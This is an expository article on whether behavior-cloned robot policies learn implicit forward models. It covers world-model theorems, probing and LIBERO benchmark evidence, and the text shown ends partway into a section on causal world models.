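# Do Behavior-Cloned Robot Policies Learn Implicit Forward Models of Their Own Actions?

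## Behavior cloning, forward models and three meanings of "implicit"

Behavior cloning teaches a robot by example. A person carries out a task many times, usually by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the robot's camera images and the person's commands. A developer then trains a neural network to reproduce those commands from the same images. The trained network is called a *policy*. It maps observations, sometimes together with a record of earlier steps and a statement of the goal, to actions. Training never requires the network to predict what a command will do to the world. Researchers disagree about whether such a policy encodes the consequences of its actions anyway, partly because "encodes" can mean several different things.

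Suppose a robot arm has to push a wooden block across a table to a target on the block's right. In every demonstration, a person places the arm's fingertip against the block and pushes right until the block reaches the target. A policy trained on a few hundred such demonstrations will also push right, often from starting positions that no demonstrator tried. One description of this behavior is that the policy pushes right because pushing right brings the block to the target. Another is that the policy reproduces a pairing in its training data, where images of a block left of its target went with rightward commands. As long as the task goes well, an observer cannot tell which description is better.

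### What behavior cloning optimizes

Training raises the probability that the policy gives to whatever the demonstrator did. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as a maximization. With the sign reversed it becomes a loss to minimize, the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ, g)

Here aₜ is the demonstrator's action at step t, hₜ is the history (earlier observations and actions, plus the current observation), g is the task, and θ is the network's adjustable weights. The sum runs over every recorded step. A step adds about 0.11 to the loss if the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

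The loss term for step t does not include the next observation, oₜ₊₁. The network receives oₜ₊₁ one step later, as part of hₜ₊₁, but as an input, not a target. The data therefore contain the consequences of pushing, but the loss favors learning them only as far as they help the network predict the demonstrator's next action.

Many recent policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). Their developers start with a network pretrained on images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations, usually by behavior cloning. RT-2 and OpenVLA, for example, represent actions as discrete tokens and generate them one at a time, as a language model generates text. Pretraining gives the policy a good deal of knowledge about objects and instructions but, as Zhu points out, does not make it an explicit model of how the environment responds to the robot's actions.

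A policy may also output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out some or all of these actions before the network processes another image. For example, a chunk of 50 commands, carried out at 50 commands per second, produces one second of movement.

Some policies produce their chunks with a *flow-matching action head*. It starts from an array of random numbers with the same shape as the chunk. The network receives this array, the observation and a progress variable τ, which begins at 0, and outputs a velocity for every number in the array. The program moves each number a small step along its velocity, increases τ, and runs the network again. When τ reaches 1, perhaps after ten steps, the array is the action chunk. A different random start can give a different chunk, which is useful where demonstrators went round an obstacle sometimes on one side and sometimes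 on the other. Each velocity is the rate at which a number in the draft commands changes with τ, which measures progress from noise to finished commands and is unrelated to time on the robot's clock. The velocities do not describe the block's motion, and none of the intermediate drafts is a forecast of the world. The training loss differs from the formula above, but its targets are still the demonstrator's actions.

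### What will happen and what would happen

A *forward model* predicts the next state from the current state and a given action, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). It approximates the *transition function*, the true probabilities of next states for each state and action. A robot with cameras rarely has access to the full state, so in practice the model often predicts the next observation from the history and the current action. An *inverse model* takes the current and next states and returns the action that leads from one to the other, such as how hard to push a block to move it to a given position.

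A policy and a forward model are two factors of a single distribution. In the notation above, the joint probability of the next action and the next observation splits as

P(oₜ₊₁, aₜ | hₜ, g) = π(aₜ | hₜ, g) · P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, g)

and behavior cloning fits the policy π while leaving the other factor alone. Summing over actions gives a third kind of predictor, which is easy to confuse with a forward model. Written with states for simplicity, it is

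P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

This is a *closed-loop prediction*, a forecast of what comes next given that the policy acts as it usually does. It averages over the policy's usual actions and doesn't predict what would happen under different ones.

On the block task the two come apart quickly. Suppose the demonstrators always push right when the block lies left of its target. Then π(right | s) equals 1, the sum has a single term, and a closed-loop predictor can be perfect without containing anything about leftward pushes. Now imagine two tables that look the same. One is an ordinary table, on which the block slides either way. The other hides a ratchet under the block that lets it slide only to the right. Demonstrations on the two tables would match image for image and command for command, and so would the policies trained on them. Yet the question "what would happen if I pushed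 left instead?" has a different answer on each table, and nothing in the demonstrations could settle it. A network pretrained on videos of ordinary objects might contain the general regularity that blocks slide both ways. That would give the right answer for the ordinary table and the wrong one for the ratchet. (Real demonstrators overshoot and nudge the block back, so real data are seldom quite this barren.)

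This distinction is an instance of a more general one in the study of causation. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reproduces Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates questions of association ("What is?") from questions of intervention ("What if I do X?"). Closed-loop prediction requires only association, whereas a forward model must predict the effects of interventions, including actions the agent never takes.

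More than thirty years ago, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, Jordan and Jacobs trained one network to balance a pole on a moving cart and another to predict, from the state and the action, how soon the pole would fall. The controller learned from errors passed back through the predictor. But the controller's action was itself a function of the state, so the predictor could get everything it needed from the state alone. It could have made reasonable predictions with arbitrary weights on the connections from the action, but then it would have been useless for working out how a different action would change the result. In practice, training tended to find sensible weights for the action. Jordan and Jacobs encouraged this with a learning rate of 0.9 on that path, against 0.3 on the path from the state, and 18 of their 20 runs ended with a balanced pole. Predictors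 can therefore learn to use actions, but accurate prediction is poor evidence that they do when the system always acts the same way in the same state.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) discusses a case very close to the block task. PaLM-E is a robot system in which a language model writes plans and a separate policy, trained to imitate people's control of a robot, turns them into movement. That policy receives some past observations along with the present one, so in principle it could detect a mismatch between the present image and what earlier images would have led it to expect. For example, if it were told to push a block East and the block moved North, it could correct its course. Butlin and colleagues object that such an expectation would concern how images normally follow one another during the task. The policy learns which outputs go with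 which sequences of inputs, and need not learn how its outputs change its inputs. They rightly leave the question open, because demonstrations do record what followed each of the demonstrator's commands. A policy that received its own past actions as well as past images would at least have data from which it might learn something better than closed-loop prediction.

### Three senses of an implicit model

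Researchers use "implicit" loosely. Oh applies the term to predictive structure inside learned representations, without a separate dynamics function. Zhu remarks that even a plain action policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. These claims differ greatly in strength, so it helps to separate three meanings. A model is *recoverable* if someone can derive it from the policy's behavior. Predictive information is *decodable* if someone can read it from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A prediction is *used* if it causally affects which action the policy chooses.

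The linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller in engineering, has a recoverable model that it does not use. A one-step version fits the block task. Let s be the block's distance from the target and let a push of size a move the block by b·a, so that the new distance is s′ = s + b·a. An engineer who wants a small remaining distance at little effort minimizes s′² + r·a², where r is the price of effort. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

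a = −k·s, with k = b / (r + b²)

When the controller runs, it only multiplies the measured distance by −k and predicts nothing. But k depends on b, the block's response to a push, so an observer who knows r can use the controller's pushes to narrow down b. If r is 1 and the pushes show that k is 0.4, then b is either 0.5 or 2. A second controller, designed for the same block with r at 0.25, distinguishes these cases because its k will be 1 if b is 0.5 and about 0.47 if b is 2. The block's response can therefore be fully recovered from the two controllers' behavior, even though neither computes where the block will go.

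The engineer used a model to design the controller, but the controller does not inherit that model. It applies a result the engineer worked out by prediction without making predictions itself, so it cannot detect that the block has become heavier and push differently. Similarly, a cloned policy could reflect the predictions of its demonstrators, who presumably had some idea of what pushing does, without making any of its own.

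Researchers usually test for decodable information with a *probe*, a small predictor, often linear, that they train on a network's activations to output some quantity of interest, such as the block's position half a second later. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information.

A policy's activations may carry predictive information that the policy doesn't use. For example, a policy might receive a block's position and velocity as input, pass both through its first layer, and give the velocity no weight in later layers. The block's next position is approximately its current position plus its velocity times the length of a step, so a linear probe on the first layer would predict the block's movement very well. Yet erasing the velocity from that layer would not change any of the policy's actions. The choice of target matters too. If the probe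 is trained on recordings of the policy's usual behavior, its success shows at most that the activations contain closed-loop information. Evidence of a forward model would require correct predictions about pushes that the policy was not going to make.

Examples of systems using a forward model are easiest to find where engineers built the model in. The Go program AlphaGo searched through the expected results of possible moves before making one. Butlin and colleagues describe an example closer to bodily control, a 2021 system that combined a forward model with delayed sensory signals to estimate its present state, then used that estimate to control its movement. In both systems, changing the prediction would change the action. Researchers can test for the same effect in a trained network, where nobody built the model in, by altering the supposed prediction, holding the rest fixed, and checking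 whether the action changes. If the network uses a prediction, that prediction must be somewhere in the activations, so a good enough probe should find it. But finding a prediction with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it.

Inspecting a system from outside is not normally enough either. Butlin and colleagues observe that a researcher may know a network's architecture, how its developers trained it and how well it controls a body, and still not know whether its performance relies on a learned model of the effects of its outputs.

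### Prediction, or the world as its own model

The idea of a forward model draws heavily on research into how animals and people move. Miall and Wolpert, in *Forward models for physiological motor control*, define it as a representation of the motor system that uses the system's current state and the motor command to predict the next state. The main argument for forward models was that visual information about the hand arrives late, and sensory feedback is useful only towards the end of a fast arm movement. If the brain sends a copy of each outgoing command (an *efference copy*) to a forward model, it can estimate where the arm is now without waiting for feedback. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan add that the same copy allows an animal to anticipate and cancel the sensations caused by its own movement.

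In *Internal models in the cerebellum* (1998), Wolpert, Miall and Kawato conceded that there was no direct evidence yet of a forward model in the cerebellum, the region they thought most likely to house one. They had better evidence for an inverse model there, from recordings in monkeys whose eyes followed a moving scene. An inverse model maps a desired change directly to a command, so it can serve as a controller by itself. A cloned policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs resembles an inverse model more than a forward one.

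In machine learning, forward models were also used to train learners when the teacher specifies the desired outcome but not the action that produces it. Jordan and Rumelhart (1991), in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, considered this problem for learners whose actions affect the outcome through an unknown physical system. A learned internal model lets the learner turn an error in the outcome into a correction of the action. Behavior cloning does not have this problem, because the demonstrations supply the actions. This removes one of the original reasons for learning a forward model, so if a cloned policy has one, it must have learned it for some other reason.

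Many people find it obvious that a behavior-cloned policy must have a forward model. Oh holds that intelligence depends on prediction and judgment from an internal model of the world, and that purely reactive behavior is not enough. On this view, a robot cannot reliably push all sorts of blocks to targets from all sorts of positions without some representation of what pushing does. No set of demonstrations covers every case, and the physics of pushing would be a compact way to get the uncovered ones right. Recent theorems formalize this idea by stating that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a recoverable model of its environment.

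Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, held nearly the opposite view. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he argued that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple kinds of intelligence, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. His robots ran several layers of control side by side, each linking sensors to motors fairly directly. The bottom layer of one robot treated every nearby object its sonar detected as a source of repulsive force and moved the robot in the direction of the sum of these forces. It had no map and did not predict collisions. Instead of predicting where a move would leave it, the robot moved and then took new sonar readings. A block-pushing policy could work the same way. It would put the finger on the side of the block away from the target, push a little, and look again. If the block veered off, the next image would show it, and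 the policy would move the finger to a new place.

Kirsh (1991), replying to Brooks in the same journal volume with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning or thought, but argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts and representations or become much simpler with them. So the dispute was always partly about how far reactive control can go, and cloned policies provide new cases. They perform tasks well beyond anything Brooks's robots attempted, yet some researchers suspect that some of these policies do little more than find the most similar stored observation and replay the actions recorded with it.

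Brooks's advice assumes that the robot can look again soon. A policy that outputs a one-second action chunk and executes all of it gets no new images during that second, so it cannot use the world in place of a model. In the study of movement, delayed feedback was an argument for the predictive view, but here the policy may not need to predict anything. Its training data contain the demonstrator's commands for that second, and a network can reproduce well-chosen commands without representing what they will do. The chunk is therefore evidence that someone anticipated the next second, but that may have been only the demonstrator.

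The answer matters for engineering and for the debate about machine consciousness. A policy that used a forward model could reject a push that would send the block off the table, even if no demonstrator had ever come near the edge. Without one, it would depend on training data that resemble the danger. Even predictions that were merely decodable would be useful, since a monitor could read them and stop the arm in time. In the consciousness debate, Butlin and colleagues drew on scientific theories and related philosophical work to produce a 2023 list of fourteen "indicator properties", features that make an AI system a better candidate for being conscious. One of them, listed under embodiment, is that the system models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. Because the model must be used, neither recovering one from behavior nor probing for it successfully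 would be enough to show that a policy has this property. Having this property would settle little by itself. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) treats such indicators as a way to inform one's degree of confidence, and *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that even an AI with every property on the 2023 list would leave the question of its consciousness open.

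## The theorem that general agents contain world models

Brooks's robots did a few things well without predicting anything. A robot that can achieve almost any goal someone names might be a different matter. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned that intuition into a theorem. They proved that if an agent performs close enough to the best possible standard on a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out the environment's transition function from the agent's choices alone. What they call a world model is a forward model with a bounded error. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone trained the agent or what is inside it, so in principle it covers cloned policies. (In 2024 Richens and Everitt had proved a related result about agents that adapt to changed environments.)

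Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues covers the remaining case by showing how to infer the model from a policy and its goals.

### Goals, competence and the error bound

The theorem assumes a simplified world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent sees the full state and the transition probabilities never change. Every state must be reachable from every other by some sequence of actions, so the agent can recover from any mistake. The block task fits these assumptions if one divides the table into squares and assumes that the block can't fall off. Suppose that when the block is on the square just left of the target, a push to the right moves it onto the target with probability P = 0.7. Otherwise the finger slips and the block ends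 up somewhere else.

A sub-goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several sub-goals in order, and their number is the *goal depth*. A *composite goal* offers a choice of such sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chance of failing the repair with its chance of not finding an engineer.

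Competence means satisfying a *regret bound*, a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance:

P(success | agent) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success | best possible policy)

The number δ is the failure rate. If the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 must achieve it at least 48% of the time. The inequality must hold for every composite goal up to depth n.

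Theorem 1 states that the policy of such an agent, if it is deterministic and n is greater than 1, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The bound is loosest at P = 0.5. With δ = 0.04, its value there is about 0.36 at depth 5, which makes the estimate nearly worthless, and about 0.10 at depth 50. Depth matters much more than reliability here. An agent that achieved only half the best possible success rate at depth 50 would still have a bound of 0.14. For any δ below 1, a large enough depth makes the bound arbitrarily small. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an unreliable agent must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

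The error bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 50 is about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof works by giving the agent composite goals that act as bets. For the push with P = 0.7, the robot can meet such a goal in two ways. It can begin by pushing right, then try the push ten times from the square beside the target, bringing the block back after each try, and succeed at most k times. Or it can begin by lifting its finger, make the same ten tries, and succeed more than k times. The opening action commits the robot to one side of the bet but doesn't affect the ten pushes that follow. To have the best chance of meeting the goal, the robot must therefore judge which outcome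 is more likely.

The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k successes in 10 | More than k | Better opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Lift the finger |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Lift the finger |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Push right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Push right |

The observer starts with a low k, raises it by one at a time, and checks only the policy's opening action, so nobody has to carry out the ten tries. An optimal agent switches at k = 7, the median of the distribution. The median is always within 1 of the number of tries times P, so dividing 7 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. (For small δ and many tries, Richens and colleagues subtract a half first, which would give 0.65 here.) Ten tries can't give a much more precise estimate, because an optimal agent would switch at 7 for any P between about 0.65 and 0.74. More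 tries narrow this range. Each try adds two sub-goals, one for getting to the right square and pushing and one for the result, and the opening action adds one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21.

A small failure rate does not change the result in this example. At k = 6, the worse side of the bet has 54% of the better side's chance of success, below the 96% required when δ = 0.04, so the agent must still choose the better side. If δ were 0.5, either choice would be acceptable at both 6 and 7, and the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8.

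The observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. Each combination takes only about as many goals as there are tries, so the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the theorem's statement suggests. This strengthens the result but makes "general" a less apt description of the agent. An agent that chooses correctly between "at most seven" and "more than seven" is already judging how likely the push is to work, so the goals in the proof are in effect a test on the transition function.

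Ordinary instructions are much easier to satisfy. Suppose someone tells the robot to move the block to the left edge, then to the target, then to the right edge, with no time limit. In a finite world where every state can be reached from every other, a robot that moves at random will eventually complete this sequence with probability 1. Its failure rate is zero on every goal of this kind, at any depth, but its behavior reveals nothing about the block. So depth alone does not require an agent to have a model. The information comes from the either-or bets, combined with sub-goals that specify what must happen at the next step. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would probably work too, but their proof relies on the bets.

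### Agents with only immediate goals

The formula gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues shows that a better proof could not supply one. The theorem concerns *myopic* agents, whose goals must all be met by the state that follows their first action. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its policy does not bound any transition probability.

The proof uses the example of a world in which all actions have the same effects. Any action is then optimal for any immediate goal, whether the probability of success is 0, 1 or anything in between. An observer who sees the robot push right to get the block onto the target can conclude only that pushing right is at least as likely to work as the alternatives, which would be true whether every action always worked or none ever did.

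In Theorem 2, "myopic" describes an agent's goals, not its training. A behavior-cloned policy that can achieve goals that take many steps therefore falls outside the theorem, even though behavior cloning scores it on one action, or one chunk of actions, at a time. A policy that copied an expert at the ten-push bets would make the same choices as the expert, and an observer could extract P from it just as easily.

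### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior. They then used a simplified algorithm that had the agents choose between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. If the probability of success, P, is 0.7, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.028, which is less than that of two failures in a row (0.09) but slightly more than that of three (0.027). An agent that prefers two failures to ten successes, and ten successes to three failures, reveals that P is around 0.72.

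The average error ranged from 0.171, for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. It fell roughly as one over the square root of depth, as the theorem would suggest. But depth here means the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average regret to 0.04, so the trend compares agents with different amounts of training. For a given agent, using deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error. The agents with the most experience had an average error of 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.034 at depth 50, and it stayed at 0.031 from depth 200 to depth 600.

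All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied a useful regret bound and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing. The algorithm still recovered the transition function fairly accurately, provided the agents did well on average.

According to the appendix, each agent in the experiment was explicitly model-based. It estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to work out the best action for each goal. The extraction algorithm saw only the agent's choices, so the experiment shows that behavior can reveal a model that an agent already has. This would also explain why the error levels off, since the algorithm can't recover anything more accurate than the estimates the agent is using. But Richens and colleagues did not test a cloned policy, or any other agent that lacked a model to begin with. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether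 such an agent acquires a model as it becomes competent, which is the interesting question about robots.

### Randomness, hidden states and uneven competence

Two of the theorem's assumptions fail for many robots. Cameras do not show the full state of the world, and a policy with a flow-matching action head can produce different actions from the same images. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

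Extraction is harder when agents can act randomly. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its side of every bet always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half, and looks for the k at which the more probable opening action changes. The bound is looser than for deterministic agents. With 24 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, it is about 0.19, compared with 0.10 under the original theorem.

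The result for hidden states holds even if all states look identical to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. After its first action, such an agent can do no better than move at random, but with unlimited time, random movement will bring it to the right state as often as the goal requires. The agent only has to know which side of the bet to take. Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, which lets an agent achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. This matters for robots, whose tasks nearly always have a time limit. The limit makes their tasks harder than the theorem's because random wandering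 no longer succeeds, but nobody has shown that a model can always be recovered from a policy that meets the limit.

Cifuentes also simplified the bets. In the original version, the two sides of a ten-try bet divide all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure between them. Cifuentes proved that comparing one run of successes with one run of failures is enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n. The algorithm that Richens and colleagues used for their experiment makes the same comparison.

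A different problem is that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no agent can satisfy a uniform regret bound at all depths unless it is optimal. The proof applies to deterministic policies that choose actions based on the current state and the goal. Small shortfalls multiply, so a policy that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on one sub-goal, and has to achieve it 100 times in a row, ends up with about 37% of the best possible rate. For any δ below 1, there is some depth at which the policy breaks the bound. This undercuts the idea that an imperfect agent will reveal an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough, because at some depth it will stop meeting the theorem's condition. Theorem 1 still applies to whatever depth an agent can manage.

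Lu and colleagues proposed examining each transition separately, using bets between exactly k and exactly k + 1 successes. They prove that if an agent satisfies the regret bound on the bets about one transition, with δ below one half, the estimate for that transition is accurate, however badly the agent performs elsewhere. For 24 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, their bound on the estimate's error is about 0.03. Even with unlimited tries, the bound would stay above 0.01 in this case, because one of its terms depends only on δ.

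Their algorithm uses the true transition probability to decide which transitions qualify. It derives a range of probabilities from the agent's choices and certifies the transition if the true value lies within that range. Lu and colleagues stress that only this filtering step needs the true value, which could come from a simulator or recorded data, and that the estimate itself uses only the agent's choices. Even so, somebody must already know how the block responds to a push before the method can certify that the robot's choices reflect that response.

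In their experiments, estimates for certified transitions became more accurate as depth increased, while the average error for the others stayed high. This result follows partly from the method, because the filter discards transitions where the agent's choices disagree with the truth. Lu and colleagues also tested an agent in a maze with 625 positions. It reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were placed at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at uncertified ones. These agents, too, planned with an explicit model that they had estimated from experience.

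### Whether cloned robot policies meet the premises

A real table has no finite list of states, and a robot that knocks a glass to the floor can't return to the state it started from. The assumptions that rule out such cases might be excusable as simplifications, but the conditions on goals and competence are harder to set aside, because the proof needs them to recover a model from the agent's behavior.

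Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. Developers usually train a policy further on demonstrations of these tasks first. The longest tasks are in the LIBERO-10 suite. Its instructions typically contain two sub-goals in sequence, such as turning on a stove and then putting a moka pot on it, according to *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports LIBERO-10 success rates of 93.5% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a VLA with a flow-matching action head, and 58% for the older OpenVLA.

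Suppose, generously, that π0.5 did as well on every composite goal of depth 2. Its failure rate would be 0.065, and at P = 0.5 the theorem would bound the error at 0.73, which is weaker than the bound of 0.5 guaranteed by always guessing one half. The theorem requires an agent to pursue sub-goals in whatever order and combination the observer specifies. These benchmarks do not test that, so counting reaching, grasping, lifting and placing as separate sub-goals would not justify using a greater depth. They also do not include bets, such as a choice between succeeding at most seven times in ten and succeeding more than seven times.

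High success rates also depend heavily on familiar object positions and instructions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which Zhou and colleagues moved the objects slightly. OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, then failed at every LIBERO task, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. When the instruction described a task outside the training set, success fell to about zero on every suite. If a good policy could have carried out those instructions, δ was close to 1, which makes the bound useless at any practical depth.

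The theorem's agents must also respond to their goals. If an agent ignores them, it opens every bet with the same action, and the extraction procedure returns a probability of 0 or 1 whatever the truth is. An earlier workshop abstract by Grant and colleagues reported something close to this. Three policies (π0.5, a variant of OpenVLA called OpenVLA-OFT, and a small policy called ACT) performed as well with an empty prompt as with the correct instruction. The full paper, which covers more than 420,000 trials on six policies, corrects that picture considerably. ACT takes no language input at all, so for ACT the comparison is empty. For the two VLAs, the effect of removing the instruction depends on the suite:

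| Suite | π0.5 with instruction | π0.5 with empty prompt | OpenVLA-OFT with instruction | OpenVLA-OFT with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 91.0% | 31.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 86.4% | 56.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% | 98.0% | 12.0% |

In the Object suite, the scene usually indicates the task, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs an instruction. In the Goal suite, the scene is compatible with several tasks, and both policies nearly always fail without an instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that language matters mainly when the scene is ambiguous, although π0.5 does considerably worse without instructions on every suite. These policies are therefore goal-conditioned to a degree, since they can use an instruction to select among tasks they were trained on.

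They are much worse at responding to what an instruction means. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Shi and colleagues replaced the target object in instructions, and the policy often stuck to the original task. One edit, from "moka pot" to "frypan", cut success from 75% to 30%, while others had little effect. A policy that puts the bowl on the plate when told "do not put the bowl on the plate" is unlikely to distinguish "at most seven" from "more than seven".

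Shi and colleagues also investigated how the instruction reaches the actions by blocking attention, the operation through which one part of the network reads from another. When they stopped π0.5 from reading the instruction while it generated its actions, success stayed between 96.5% and 99% on three suites but fell to 39% on LIBERO-10. The same intervention reduced OpenVLA's success to zero on all four suites. Blocking the exchange between image and text earlier, while the network was processing its inputs, cut π0.5's success on the Goal suite to 11.5%, so its high scores on the three easier suites don't mean that it ignores language there. π0.5 has apparently mixed much of what it needs from the instruction into its representation of the image by the time it generates its actions.

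Grant and colleagues found further reason to doubt that these policies pursue goals flexibly. They recorded the activations of π0.5's action-generating network during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. Excluding near-ties, the robot's movements matched the recorded task more closely than the instructed one in 99.6% of comparisons. The robot completed the instructed task in 2.6% of 1,968 trials. The effect was weaker in other policies, where the rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. In tests on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimeters from its recorded position. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, and the gripper closed even if nothing was there.

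They interpret this as evidence that the policy stores motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because they overwrote the last two of the network's 18 layers at every step, which left almost no computation that could have taken the new scene into account. A policy that tracked objects in its earlier layers would also have replayed the old movement. The arm did go to the object's new position when they left the activations alone. The failures on moved objects in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark are better evidence of inflexibility, because the policy ran without interference there.

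None of the policies in these tests comes close to meeting the theorem's premises. Most of the tests used models that developers had trained further on a small set of tasks, which may have narrowed what the models respond to. A newer policy that reliably followed unfamiliar instructions would be a better candidate, though it would still have to handle long sequences and something like the bets. Today's policies could still have a forward model, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for a recoverable one. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn a model and still fail the regret bound, for example because it plans badly.

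### Encoded in the policy, but not necessarily used

If a cloned policy did satisfy every premise, the theorem would show that the policy encodes a world model that can be recovered from it. Richens and colleagues are explicit that they do not prove the agent uses this model for planning or anything else. The proof refers only to the agent's choices, so a huge table listing the right opening action for every bet would satisfy the premises as well as a planner would.

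The paper also argues that, because the policy is a function of the network's activations, the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model too, which would support searching for such models with probes. This is true of the activations taken together, across all the goals the agent might receive, but the model need not be present at any one time. The observer reconstructs the transition function by combining the agent's choices in thousands of separate bets, and the network processes only one bet at a time. When the robot chooses between at most six successes and more than six, its activations need to carry the decision to lift its finger, but not the number 0.7 or a prediction of where the block will go.

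## Theorems about robustness, regulation and memory

A robot that keeps choosing well after someone wets the blocks or tampers with the equipment seems to know how these changes affect its task. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a formal version of this idea in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, a year before the result about goals. Their agent has a single objective, but its environment changes. If the agent does well under a large enough set of changes, an observer can work out the environment's causal structure from the agent's choices.

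### Reading causes from choices

The theorem represents a task as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. Chance variables describe the environment, a decision variable represents the agent's choice, and a utility variable gives the score. The probabilities for each chance variable depend only on the variables with arrows into it. Arrows into the decision variable show what the agent sees before it chooses.

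A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. It can fix the variable at one value, shift it (as when someone moves an object five centimeters to the left), or swap its values. A mixture applies one such intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Richens and Everitt use only local rules because these are well defined whatever the true causal graph is. A rule that made one variable depend on another could create a loop if the first already caused the second.

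A robot on a production line has to choose between a grip for dry blocks and a grip for wet ones. It scores 1 if the grip suits the block and 0 otherwise. A device further up the line is off 80% of the time. When the device is off, 70% of the blocks are dry, and when it is on, only 10% are. The device could be a washer, which makes blocks wet, or a warning lamp, which lights up more often when a block is wet. Either could produce exactly the same records, so nobody could tell from them alone which it is.

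An observer can find out by telling the robot which mixture of interventions is in force and noting which grip it chooses. The robot sees neither the device nor the block, since hiding an agent's inputs is one of the permitted changes. Suppose someone holds the device off with probability q, and otherwise wets the block by hand. If the device is a washer, the dry grip succeeds with probability 0.7q and the wet grip with probability 0.3q + (1 − q), which is 1 − 0.7q. An optimal robot therefore switches from the wet grip to the dry grip as q rises past 1/1.4, or about 0.71, where the two probabilities are equal. The observer varies q to find this switching point, then divides 1 by twice its value to get 0.7, the chance that a block is dry when the device is held off.

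| Device | Dry blocks, if a washer | Choice changes at | Dry blocks, if a lamp | Choice changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held off | 70% | q = 0.71 | 58% | q = 0.86 |
| Held on | 10% | q = 0.56 | 58% | q = 0.86 |
| Left alone | 58% | q = 0.86 | 58% | q = 0.86 |

When a washer is held on, the wet grip is already the better choice, so the other part of the mixture has to dry the block instead. The value of q differs between holding the washer off and holding it on, which shows that the washer affects the blocks. With a lamp, q stays the same throughout. The observer can also work out how often the washer runs. If it is off with probability p, then 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.58, so p = 0.8 and the washer runs 20% of the time. The observer varies q until the agent's choice changes, as with k in the bets on ten pushes.

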